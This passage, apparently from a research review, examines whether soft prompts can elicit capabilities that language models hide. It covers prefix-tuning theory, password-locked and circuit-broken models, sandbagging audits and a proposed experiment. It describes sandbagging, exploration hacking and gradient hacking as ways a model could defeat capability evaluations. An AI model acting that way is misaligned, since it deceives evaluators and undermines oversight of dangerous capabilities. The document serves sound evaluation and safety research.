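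The optimizer can compute the gradient, as Nordby says, but the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the current vectors, so it may not help find a distant prompt that works. Suppose a model hacks only when its input contains a certain ten-digit code. If nine correct digits have the same effect as none, the gradient is close to zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. The evaluator also lacks the examples containing the code that the developer used to train in this behavior. Her vectors don't have to spell out the code, since they might trigger the same activity inside the model by another route, but Nordby's argument doesn't guarantee that they will.

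Nordby warns that failing to elicit a skill with handwritten prompts does not prove its absence, and he has separate reservations about soft prompts. A model might somehow have learned to predict ordinary text less well than it could. Since this behaviour would have survived the original training even though the gradient worked against it, he accepts that a soft prompt trained in the same way might fail to remove it. He doubts that current architectures make this possible. He also points out that if a skill needs a very long soft prompt, eliciting it depends on the model attending accurately to all of the prompt's vectors.

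He has suggested an experiment to test his method. Researchers would fine-tune a model to behave in a certain way on some inputs, then check whether soft prompts could elicit that behaviour. If fine-tuning could instil a behaviour that soft prompts never elicited, he would consider this strong evidence against using them to test for dangerous capabilities. If large, well-trained soft prompts always succeeded, he would trust them more.

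### What a prefix can change in an attention layer

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) worked out mathematically what adding vectors to the start of the input can change when the weights are frozen, which gives some idea of where soft prompts might fail. They begin with a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

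For the token at position *i*, the layer computes a positive number $e_{ij}$ for every position *j*, which measures how relevant that position is. It divides these numbers by their sum to get the shares of attention $A_{ij}$. The output $t_i$ is an average of information from all the positions, weighted by these shares:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{\sum_{r=1}^{p} e_{ir}}, \qquad t_i = \sum_{j=1}^{p} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

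Here $x_j$ is the vector at position *j*, *p* is the number of tokens, and the frozen matrix $W_V$ determines what information the layer takes from each vector.

Now the evaluator puts one trained vector *s* in front. The numbers $e_{ij}$ for the original tokens stay the same, because they depend only on those tokens and the frozen weights. The new vector adds a term $e_{i0}$ to the sum and takes a share $a_i$ of the attention. What remains for the other tokens shrinks by the same factor for all of them:

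$$a_i = \frac{e_{i0}}{e_{i0} + \sum_{r=1}^{p} e_{ir}}, \qquad A'_{ij} = (1 - a_i)\,A_{ij}$$

$$t'_i = a_i\, W_V s + (1 - a_i)\, t_i$$

The new output is therefore a mixture of the old output and a vector from the prefix. Suppose three tokens have relevance numbers of 6, 3 and 1, so they get 60, 30 and 10 percent of the attention. If a prefix vector with a relevance of 10 is added, it gets half of the attention, and the tokens get 30, 15 and 5 percent. The first token still gets twice as much attention as the second, whatever *s* is.

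A longer prefix can push the output in more directions, because each of its vectors receives its own share of the attention. The prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined used little of this flexibility, because the model divided attention among their vectors in nearly the same way for every input.

The researchers tested the consequences on small transformers they had trained. They trained a one-layer model to sort ten digits into ascending order. Full fine-tuning then got it to sort them into descending order with 85 percent accuracy, but a one-vector prefix got zero percent. The frozen layer selected the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not make it select the largest.

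Another model was trained on four tasks, with nothing in the input to indicate which one to do: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. It did each task about a quarter of the time. Adding a prefix could make it do any one of the four with 90 to 98 percent accuracy. In a 40-layer model trained on the same tasks, a ten-vector prefix also combined two of them, sorting the digits and adding one, with 93 percent accuracy. Accuracy was only 1 percent on a task that required counting how often each digit appeared.

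On a counting task, LoRA reached 92 percent in a four-layer model, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored zero. Too few parameters therefore can't explain the prefix's failure.

These results support Nordby's preference for changing only the input, since the prefixes brought out or combined existing skills but did not teach the new ones. The results are less worrying for an evaluator than they look, because the models lacked the skills that the prefixes failed to produce. Petrov and colleagues suggest that when prefix-tuning fails at a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires.

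A model could have most of a skill and still need a change in attention to use it. Suppose fine-tuning altered a model's first layer so that it no longer attended to the lines of a program where flaws usually occur, but left the later layers' ability to exploit those flaws intact. A small change to the weights could restore the first layer's old attention pattern, but a soft prompt could not. This case is hypothetical, but an evaluator would want her test to detect the capability.

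### How much later layers help

A prefix in one layer can change the pattern of attention in the next. Write μ for $W_V s$, the vector that the prefix contributes. The second layer compares the first layer's outputs at positions *i* and *j*, both of which now contain some of μ. Leaving out a constant factor and the parts of the network between the two attention layers, the score that determines how much *i* attends to *j* becomes

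$$a_i a_j\, \mu^{\top} H \mu \;+\; (1-a_i)\,a_j\, t_i^{\top} H \mu \;+\; a_i (1-a_j)\, \mu^{\top} H t_j \;+\; (1-a_i)(1-a_j)\, t_i^{\top} H t_j$$

The frozen matrix *H* determines which kinds of token attend to which. The last term is the original score, scaled down. The third term contains $t_j$ but not $t_i$, so the prefix can increase attention to certain kinds of token. In a hacking exercise, it might make the model attend more to every line that copies data into memory. But none of the new terms compares $t_i$ with $t_j$. If the model could not already match each of those lines with the line that sets the size of the same buffer, the prefix could not add that ability here, but fine-tuning could by changing *H*.

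Real models have many more layers, with other processing in between, which makes the effects hard to predict. Petrov and colleagues still expect the limits to be severe, but they acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems, and they leave open how far the limits apply to large language models. Their analysis also may not cover soft prompts placed after the question, because the prompt's deeper representations then depend on the question. An evaluator could try both positions, though Li and Liang got worse results when they inserted trained activations between the input and the output than when they used a prefix.

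Li and Liang's experiments rank three methods by expressive power, with text prompts at the bottom, trained input embeddings in the middle and prefix-tuning at the top. Performance dropped significantly when they trained only the input embeddings. Petrov and colleagues derive the same order, and also show that a model can produce more outputs when prompted with vectors than with words. Prompting LLaMA-7B with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, one at a time, gave 24,426 different completions. Varying a single vector instead gave at least 46,812 different ten-token sequences.

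Someone with the weights can therefore run more powerful tests than a soft prompt. If a soft prompt fails, the evaluator can try prefix-tuning, which supplies fresh vectors to every layer. Success with prefix-tuning would show that someone with the weights can get the performance, but it would be weaker evidence of a hidden skill than success with a soft prompt, for the same reason that Nordby rejected prefix-tuning.

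### Theorems that seem to remove the limit

Petrov, Torr and Bibi later proved a result that seems to contradict their first one. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) shows that prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function, meaning one whose output does not jump when the input changes slightly. It also gives bounds on how long the prefix must be for a given precision. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the sequence's length, according to the review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025).

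The results are compatible because, with a long enough prefix, nearly all of a token's attention can go to the prefix vectors that match it, and those vectors can supply the answer. The relative attention among the other tokens stays the same, but it has almost no effect on the output.

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) construct soft prompts that make an attention layer with random weights imitate a standard statistical method. The method estimates a function's value at a new point by averaging known values, with more weight on nearby points. A random layer contains no such values, so the prompt has to provide them. Greater precision requires a longer prompt, larger numbers in the prompt or a wider layer.

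A soft prompt that stored a complete method of hacking would teach the model the task rather than help an evaluator find a hidden skill. The evaluator also could not rely on 16 vectors trained on 2,000 exercises to store such a method.

Some other theorems depend on a transformer designed for the proof. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) replace an infinite class of functions with a finite list of close approximations, then construct a transformer that computes whichever function on the list the soft prompt specifies. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. An evaluator has to test an existing model, which nobody designed to respond to prompts in this way.

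### A task that no prompt length can fit

Wang and colleagues also prove that no soft prompt, however long, can make a given one-layer transformer reproduce certain small datasets they construct for it. The inputs in these datasets share a token.

In an invented example of how this can happen, a model has to label two short programs "safe" or "vulnerable". Both programs end in the same token, where the model gives its label. The attention layer's output at that token is a single number, 0 for the first program and 1 for the second. The rest of the network answers "safe" for numbers below 0.5 and "vulnerable" for numbers above it. But the first program is vulnerable and the second is safe, so the model gets both wrong.

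By the formula derived earlier, a soft prompt pulls both numbers towards some value *v*. However many vectors the prompt has, *v* is the same for both programs, because their last token is the same and so weighs the prompt's vectors in the same proportions. Raising the first number from 0 to more than 0.5 requires *v* to be above 0.5, but lowering the second from 1 to less than 0.5 requires *v* to be below 0.5, so no soft prompt can do both.

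This model distinguishes the two programs perfectly and gives the wrong answer every time. Reversing its final step would reveal the information an evaluator is looking for, but no soft prompt can do this. In a deeper network, a soft prompt might change how later layers use the number, so the example does not prove that an ability could stay hidden this way in a large model.

Wang and colleagues extend their analysis to deeper transformers and give conditions under which no soft prompt can make two different inputs produce the same output. However, they require the output vectors to match the targets exactly, while a language model only has to make the right token the most probable, which is much easier.

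### Mixtures of tasks and new tasks

Genewein and colleagues derive two further limits from probability theory. They argue that training on many tasks makes a model's predictions approach those of a Bayesian calculation, which assigns each task a probability and updates it with every new token. If τ is the task, *s* the prompt and $x_{<n}$ the tokens so far, the prediction for the next token is

$$\Pr(x_n \mid s, x_{<n}) = \int \Pr(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\,\Pr(\tau \mid s, x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

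The prompt acts as extra evidence about the task. If the evaluator wants a single task from the original training, a long enough prompt can put nearly all the probability on that task.

A prompt may be unable to adapt a model to a mixture of tasks. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, then tried to adapt the networks to a setting with only two equally common kinds of coin, one landing heads 20 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. An ideal prompt would leave some probability on each kind and none on the biases in between. But evidence about a single coin makes one range of biases more likely, so no sequence of heads and tails can produce separate peaks at 20 and 80 percent.

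The exact calculations below show the effect on predictions. Each figure is the probability that the next flip will be heads.

| Flips seen so far | Best prediction for the two coins | Original predictor, no prompt | Prompt of one head and one tail | Prompt of five heads and five tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 68% | 67% | 60% | 54% |
| 5 heads | 80% | 86% | 78% | 65% |
| 10 heads | 80% | 92% | 86% | 73% |

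Without a prompt, the predictor's estimate rises above 80 percent because its training included coins with a stronger bias. A balanced prompt keeps the estimate lower but also makes the predictor slower to respond to the first few flips.

Soft prompts might escape this limit because they can put a network into internal states that no sequence of heads and tails would produce. When the target was a single coin with a 20 percent chance of heads, a soft prompt of six vectors gave the best possible predictions and beat all 64 sequences of six real flips. When the target was the mixture of two coins, soft prompts improved the pretrained network's predictions but could not make them optimal, though fine-tuning the weights could. Yet a soft prompt brought an untrained transformer close to the best predictions on the same mixture. The obstacle therefore seems to come from what the network learned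 in pretraining rather than from a general weakness of soft prompts.

If the evaluator's exercises cover 20 kinds of software flaw, they are also a mixture. The analogy to coin flips is loose, because a program contains many more clues to its flaw than a single flip gives about a coin's bias. But if one soft prompt fails on the whole collection, she could train a separate one for each kind of flaw.

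The other limit concerns substantially new tasks, which require behaviour unlike anything the model learned in training. A slightly different coin would not count as substantially new. If a soft prompt fails on a task that is, that would usually be the right result, since the model does not have the skill. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what is substantially new to a leading model, because its training data cover an enormous range of tasks and it may be able to work out sophisticated methods itself.

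### When training rewards the wrong behaviour

Even if a suitable soft prompt exists, the training data may not lead to it. Redwood Research discusses several ways this can happen when evaluators train a model to bring out its capabilities. Much of the discussion is conjecture, and it covers training in general, including training that changes the weights.

A soft prompt can miss a capability if the model is better at the task than the people who wrote the example solutions. Gradient descent makes those solutions more probable, so a soft prompt trained on a mediocre programmer's exploits may make an excellent hacker write mediocre ones. There is some evidence that models work differently from people. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human participants did. Imitating people might lower the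 agents' scores, but this is conjecture.

People can partly make up for their limitations by taking more time, such as a week on a solution the model would produce in five minutes. A stronger model can also write the solutions, as in Zhang and colleagues' work on software repair, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use. If the model occasionally solves an exercise without help, the evaluator could train the soft prompt on those solutions, which at least match how the model solves problems.

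Training tasks may also be too unlike the test tasks. In Redwood Research's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. One of the test tasks is colluding with other models. A model that sandbags only on collusion would never sandbag during training, so training could not remove the behaviour. For the hacking evaluator, testing on kinds of flaw that were absent from training helps to show that the soft prompt did not teach the skill, but it also makes the prompt more likely to miss a skill the model already has.

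A subtler mismatch is that the model sees someone else's text during training but its own during the test. It could in principle recognise the difference and underperform only when continuing its own work. Redwood Research suggests mixing human and model-written passages within the training solutions, or watching for a widening gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it writes them. Such a gap can also appear when the model isn't deliberately underperforming. Soft prompts greatly lowered the loss of Nordby's chess models, yet the models still struggled to write legal moves, perhaps because the prompts had improved little besides the format.

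Redwood Research expects that training will often remove sandbagging quickly, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse", and models need very few examples to stop refusing. If so, a short soft prompt might be enough. But if a model sandbags on only a few training tasks, the sandbagging adds little to the total loss, so training may leave it in place.

Without written solutions, an evaluator could use reinforcement learning. The model attempts the exercises, and training adjusts the soft prompt to make successful attempts more likely. If the model never tries a strategy that works, training has no successes to reinforce. A model that deliberately avoids promising strategies is "exploration hacking". Redwood Research presents this as a possibility and thinks simple countermeasures would often work. For example, people could suggest a strategy and check that the model really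 attempts it. The evaluator should provide suggestions in any case, because an honest model might also never find a working exploit.

Gradient hacking is more speculative. In the version Redwood Research describes, a model checks whether its objective is intact and fails badly if it isn't. Any small change to the objective then makes performance worse, so gradient descent doesn't change it. According to the post, this might not work and would probably take very advanced abilities. Training a soft prompt leaves the weights and any objective stored in them frozen, so the model would instead have to make every small improvement to the input vectors look harmful. Adding noise to the model is one possible countermeasure.

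### Long tasks

Many evaluations of leading models now give the model a computer and let it work through a long series of steps. Nordby hopes evaluators will use soft prompts alongside such tests, but his experiments did not include tasks like these. Zhang and colleagues' improvement in software repair is more encouraging, because fixing a real program usually takes many steps, but the improvement relied on a stronger model's solutions.

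Nordby's argument about transparency applies to systems that are differentiable from end to end, and an agent using a computer is not one. When the model runs a command, the computer's output does not vary smoothly with the soft prompt, so the evaluator cannot backpropagate through the operating system. The evaluator can train on records of successful work or use reinforcement learning, but both have the weaknesses already described.

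A soft prompt may also lose influence as the output gets longer. If 16 vectors each have a relevance of 10 in the attention formula and the ordinary tokens after them have a relevance of 1, the vectors get half the attention when 160 tokens follow them and only about 1 percent when 16,000 do. Training could compensate by giving the vectors much higher relevance, but then the model might pay too little attention to the task at the beginning. Yu and colleagues prove a related result for text prompts. If a transformer can't solve a long task, a much shorter prompt will probably not enable it to, because the prompt has little effect on the later part of the output. A prompt much longer than the task can make the transformer give the same answer to every question of a given length that ends in the same token. Their proofs do not cover soft prompts, but an evaluator could test for lost influence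 by comparing a soft prompt placed only at the start with one inserted again before each step.

Redwood Research raises a deeper problem with skills that a model learns while working. A future model might practise learning for days during training and turn out to be able to learn for a month, even though gradient descent never trained it on anything that long. Researchers already know that networks with a running memory often fail to converge when trained on very long sequences. The rest is conjecture, but it challenges the premise of Nordby's argument, because gradient descent could train the model and might still be unable to find a skill that emerged only on tasks longer than those used in training.

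An evaluator can test the stages of an attack separately, with one soft prompt for finding a flaw, another for exploiting it and a third for avoiding detection. Each prompt then has a shorter task and a clearer training signal. Even if the model succeeds at every stage, the evaluator still has to test whether it can carry out the whole attack. If it fails at one, the evaluator knows where to concentrate the next search, but the failure doesn't prove that the model can't complete that stage.

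## Testing elicitation on models known to hide a capability

Researchers test how often elicitation misses a skill by measuring the skill in a model, training the model to hide it, and then checking how much of it each elicitation method recovers. Most of these tests use text prompts, fine-tuning or edits to the model's internal activity, so their evidence about soft prompts is mainly indirect.

### Locking a skill behind a password

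In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In their programming test, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote good code when it saw the password and otherwise wrote code like Pythia-1B's. They then tried to get the good code without the password.

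They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can tell the model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. A password is reasonable because it contains no information about programming. A soft prompt might not be, because its vectors could hold the equivalent of the dictionary.

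Later studies report recovery, the share of the hidden performance that a method brings back. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, define it as

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{method}} - a_{\text{locked}}}{a_{\text{honest}} - a_{\text{locked}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{locked}}$ is the model's accuracy when it hides the skill, $a_{\text{honest}}$ is its accuracy when it does not, and $a_{\text{method}}$ is the locked model's accuracy when the tester applies the method. Suppose a model solves 5 percent of hacking exercises without the password and 65 percent with it, and a soft prompt raises the score without the password to 50 percent. The soft prompt closes 45 points of the 60-point gap, so the recovery is 75 percent, although the model still fails half of the exercises.

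Recovery can exceed 100 percent if the method also teaches the model something, or if the test sample is favourable. Recovery also means little when the gap is small. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) told one small model to answer wrongly, but its accuracy fell only from 90 to 86 percent. Their method recovered 100 percent of that gap, or four questions out of 100.

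### What a few demonstrations can do

Greenblatt and colleagues mostly tried fine-tuning, which worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a full written solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

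Fine-tuning on one set of problems also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When good demonstrations were unavailable, reinforcement learning could still recover most of the performance if the model started from tolerable ones.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained the locked model on answers from a weaker model, it did better than the weaker model but never matched its own performance with the password, however many answers they used. The experiment confirms the danger, discussed earlier, of training an excellent hacker on a mediocre programmer's exploits.

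In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the skill harder to recover by applying circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity, to password-locked models. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden skill in both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models. Activation steering, which shifts the model's internal vectors in a chosen direction, failed on both. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. They concluded that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can, and found signs that combining techniques helps.

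### An auditing game

These experimenters knew that their models were hiding something, but a real evaluator doesn't know whether a model is hiding something and may suspect an honest one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with researchers from the AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI developer Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

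Two of the five were sandbaggers. The red team made both by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one. "Cedar" underperformed on many tasks unless its prompt began with a password. "Oak" underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its password was a two-space indentation in the tool descriptions instead of the usual four.

The red team also gave some models odd but harmless traits to mislead the blue team. One honest model, "Baobab", overused double negatives, and another, "Maple", sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. A third, "Yew", was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model with suspiciously low scores.

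In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and was not allowed to train the models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only Oak correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90 percent for all three honest models, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

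In the second phase they had another 80 hours and could train on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model. Training on a single demonstration raised Cedar's scores so much that they put its probability of sandbagging at 96 percent. They became less suspicious of Maple. But they did not have time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, and their estimate for it fell from 93 to 49 percent. In the end they classified two of the five models correctly.

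After the game, the researchers found that one correct demonstration of the test task fully restored the performance of both sandbaggers. Neither training on tasks where a model was not sandbagging nor training against refusals helped. Greenblatt and colleagues did find that fine-tuning spreads from one set of problems to another, but their models had hidden their skill on the training problems as well, so the training had sandbagging to overcome. Oak performed normally on everything except hacking, so demonstrations of other tasks had no sandbagging to correct. Redwood Research's hypothetical model that sandbags only on collusion would pose the same problem.

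Training sometimes raised the scores of honest models as well. Baobab improved on difficult science questions, and both Baobab and Yew improved at tic-tac-toe. A blue team that treated every improvement as evidence of sandbagging would have wrongly flagged both models. Taylor and colleagues therefore warn that training on the test task is a poor way to detect sandbagging, though they recommend it for removing possible sandbagging.

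If a soft prompt raises a model's hacking score from 5 to 60 percent, the evaluator can report the 60 percent, but here too she can't infer from the increase that the model was hiding anything on purpose. Repeating the training on honest models of similar ability would show how large an increase to expect without sandbagging. Evaluators can't estimate this from the game, because it had one blue team and, counting a trial round, ten models.

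### How the locks work

Le and colleagues revisited the finding that activation steering fails. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a vector. They averaged these vectors over about 40 questions that the model answered honestly and the same questions when it was sandbagging. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *v*, scaled to length one. If *h* is the vector on a new question, they replace it with

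$$h' = h - (h^{\top}v)\,v + t\,v$$

The product $h^{\top}v$ measures how far *h* extends along *v*. The formula replaces that amount with *t*, its average during honest answers, and leaves the rest of *h* unchanged. They call this reference-grafting.

In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the value along *v* was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when the password unlocked it. As the researchers raised the value, accuracy stayed low until roughly +31, about 61 percent of the way, and then climbed steeply. Setting the value to zero therefore fell well short of that point and recovered only about a third of the gap on average. Steering that pushes the vector in the right direction can fail in the same way if no one checks where the vector ends up.

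Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reference-grafting recovered 94 to 101 percent of the gap on multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 percent. Adding random noise to the weights, another proposed method, recovered at most 3 percent. Reference-grafting also recovered 94 and 99 percent on two of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released.

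However, the researchers obtained the honest vectors by giving the model the password, and an evaluator with the password wouldn't need the graft. When they estimated the direction without the password, recovery fell to about 28 percent. They argue that a few honest answers on a harmless subject would be enough, because a direction found with school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge about biological hazards. But the evaluator would still have to get those honest answers from a model that hides its skill in the same way.

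This threshold may also matter when training a soft prompt. If a lock releases the skill only when some internal value has moved most of the way, the evaluator could see no improvement in the score for much of training, even while the loss is falling. Getting every exercise wrong is therefore not enough reason to abandon a run. None of these studies measured whether soft prompts cross the threshold in this way, but it would be simple to check.

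Tan and colleagues propose an explanation for why the graft works only in some layers. Early layers encode the password's absence along one direction, and a later layer uses this signal to determine the answer. Changing the signal just before the answer is determined restores the skill. Changing it earlier may have no effect, because a later layer can write it again, and changing it afterwards has no effect. They tested 33 versions of three models, each made to sandbag by a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In 28 of the versions, a graft at a single layer recovered at least 70 percent of the gap.

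It failed on all 15 of their circuit-broken models, where recovery was typically between 1 and 5 percent. Training had pushed the vectors in these models' middle layers away from their normal values at every token whenever the password was missing. No single direction accounts for the lock, and each of these layers disrupts the activity again after the graft. The models still have the skill, because they answer normally when given the password.

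The scoring method can also hide a failure. Le and colleagues tried their graft on a circuit-broken model from Hofstätter and colleagues and appeared to recover 89 percent of the gap when they scored only the most probable answer letter. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and coherent recovery was only 35 percent. The evaluator in the hacking example is less likely to make this mistake, because an incoherent exploit won't run.

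### When prompting beats fine-tuning

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Hofstätter and colleagues' Mistral models. For five-shot prompting, they put five solved questions before the new one. For prefilling, they wrote the opening of the model's reply so that it committed the model to giving the correct answer. For their own method, they found attention heads (parts of an attention layer) whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads during sandbagging, and trained small adjustments to those heads. The results are accuracies in percent, not recovery rates.

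| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot prompting | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Prefilled answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Adjusted attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

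On the password-locked base model, solved examples in the prompt beat LoRA by almost 19 points and full fine-tuning by almost 30. An evaluator who only fine-tuned, as advised, would have missed about half of what this model could do. But on the circuit-broken base model, five-shot prompting scored about 30 points below both forms of fine-tuning.

The small number of demonstrations may explain much of the conflict with earlier work. In their main experiments, on models prompted to underperform, Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations for fine-tuning. If they also used four on the locked models, the training answers were four letters, which carry at most eight bits of information. A model can memorize four letters without changing how it answers other questions. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to unlock multiple-choice answers. Taylor and colleagues succeeded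 with single demonstrations, but these came from a stronger model, on tasks that often involved written reasoning or code. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. LoRA on the password-locked base model had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, compared with 1.0 for the adjusted attention heads.

This does not explain why the same methods did so much better on the circuit-broken base model. Circuit breaking also disrupts the model's activity on the solved examples in a five-shot prompt, so the model may be unable to use them. Fine-tuning can change the weights that cause the disruption. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a prefilled answer, like a five-shot prompt, does not change the weights, yet it got the highest score on that model.

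Fine-tuning does not always defeat circuit breaking. It recovered no more than 19 percent of the gap on Le and colleagues' circuit-broken version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Circuit-broken models differ in size, training data and how strongly the training disrupts them. Tan and colleagues set that strength separately for each of their three models, because too much disruption destroyed the skill even with the password and too little left the lock weak.

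The ranking of methods therefore depends on the lock, the type of answer and the number of demonstrations. An evaluator won't know the lock, so she should try several methods, choose the best on one set of questions, and report its score on another. A low LoRA score should not reassure her if a simple text prompt scores higher. For multiple-choice tests, she should fine-tune on hundreds of examples before concluding that fine-tuning doesn't work.

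### Trained vectors on models with hidden skills

A soft prompt changes only the model's input, as solved examples do, but it is trained on demonstrations, as LoRA is. It could therefore share the weaknesses of both methods, and only a direct test can show whether it does.

The nearest detailed evidence is in *Soft Prompt Threats*, where Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) trained input vectors on models that had undergone unlearning, which is further training intended to remove particular knowledge. One was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Schwinn's team asked it 55 questions about the books.

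| Model and method | Questions answered correctly | How they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary prompt | 34.5% | One try |
| Unlearned model, ordinary prompt | 3.6% | One try |
| Unlearned model, repeated sampling | 27.8% | Any correct answer in 100 tries |
| Unlearned model, best trained vectors | 30.9% | Any correct answer over many tries |
| Unlearned model, vectors and sampling | 38.2% | Any correct answer over many tries |

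The trained vectors recovered 88 percent of the lost performance by the recovery formula, but that figure compares many tries with one. Repeated sampling without trained vectors recovered 78 percent, a difference of about two questions. The vectors' 30.9 percent score also includes answers that the researchers read from the model's intermediate layers. The best vectors scored 25.5 percent on the model's normal output alone, slightly less than repeated sampling.

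Most of the supposedly deleted knowledge was evidently still in the model, but trained vectors were hardly necessary to find it. The vectors probably did not teach the model the answers, since the researchers checked that the training text contained none of them. Vectors trained on a quarter of the questions also reached 28.6 percent on the rest. Longer soft prompts did worse, with accuracy in normal output falling from 25.5 percent with one or five vectors to 16.4 percent with twenty. The researchers attribute this to overfitting.

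A second experiment used TOFU, a collection of invented facts. Schwinn and colleagues taught these to a Llama 2 model, which could not have learned them elsewhere, and then used two unlearning methods to remove them. Under ordinary prompting, the overlap in wording between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. With trained vectors it rose to between 0.49 and 0.54, and it reached 0.52 on questions kept out of training. Overlap in wording is a loose measure, because an answer can share many words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong.

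Unlearning is meant to delete knowledge, whereas a lock is meant to hide it. Le and colleagues did train a soft prompt, among other methods, on a locked model, their circuit-broken one, and it recovered at most 2 percent of the gap. They mention this in a single sentence and do not give the prompt's length, the number of training examples or the learning rate, so we can't judge how hard they searched.

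Even so, the result shows why a failed search gives no upper bound on a hidden capability. A successful soft prompt almost certainly existed. With the password, the same model came within four percentage points of its original accuracy, and vectors set to the password's own embeddings would have had the same effect as typing it. As long as the soft prompt was long enough and in the right place, its training missed a solution that would have recovered nearly all of the original accuracy.

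Other solutions probably existed too. Tan and colleagues stored the internal activity that the password produces and inserted it while the model answered questions without the password. This restored all of the hidden skill in both password-locked and circuit-broken models. They prove that the procedure is equivalent to putting the password in the prompt, so full recovery was expected. But stored activity from a wrong password worked equally well if the password had the same general format, even with different digits or a different word. Without the vertical bars around it, the correct password recovered only 60 to 70 percent of the skill. The first few tokens of the password recovered part of the skill, and more tokens recovered more.

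That is encouraging for soft prompts, because gradient descent can make progress on a lock that opens gradually, unlike the ten-digit code imagined earlier. Training can still fail to find a way to open the lock, as it did with Le and colleagues' soft prompt. They point out that, in jailbreaking research, vectors optimised separately for each input have defeated circuit breakers. An evaluator could try this, but would have to ensure that the training target for each question did not reveal its answer.

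### An experiment that would fill the gap

Le and colleagues compared methods on eleven plain password-locked models, and Niyigaba and colleagues compared methods on both kinds of lock, but neither comparison included soft prompts. An evaluator who gets a low soft-prompt score therefore has very little evidence about how often the method misses a skill the model has. Nordby suggests training a behaviour into a model and looking for it with soft prompts, which would provide some of that evidence, with a few additions.

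The experimenters could invent a small programming language, so that no model knows it beforehand. They would teach it to one copy of a model, then train that copy to use it only when given a password. A second copy would learn the language without the password training, and a third would never learn it. The experimenters would then train a soft prompt for each copy, using the same prompt length and the same examples.

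| Result without the password | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The locked copy improves greatly and the untaught copy does not | The soft prompt reveals the hidden skill |
| Both improve by about the same amount | The soft prompt may be teaching the language |
| Neither improves | The soft prompt misses a skill that the locked copy has |

Suppose the locked copy solves 5 percent of the tasks without the password, 80 percent with it and 70 percent with a soft prompt. The soft prompt then recovers 87 percent of the gap. If the untaught copy also reaches 50 percent with its soft prompt, much of that recovery may be due to teaching, which we couldn't tell from the recovery rate alone. The copy that learned the language without a lock would show how much a soft prompt improves performance when there is nothing to unlock.

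The experiment should vary the length of the soft prompt, perhaps from one vector to 64, and the number of training examples, from one to a thousand. It should compare soft prompts with five-shot prompting, prefilled answers, prefix-tuning and LoRA, using the same examples for each. It should also include circuit-broken models and models like Oak that hide a skill only on certain tasks. Much of this work could start with the models that Hofstätter et al. and Taylor et al. have already released.

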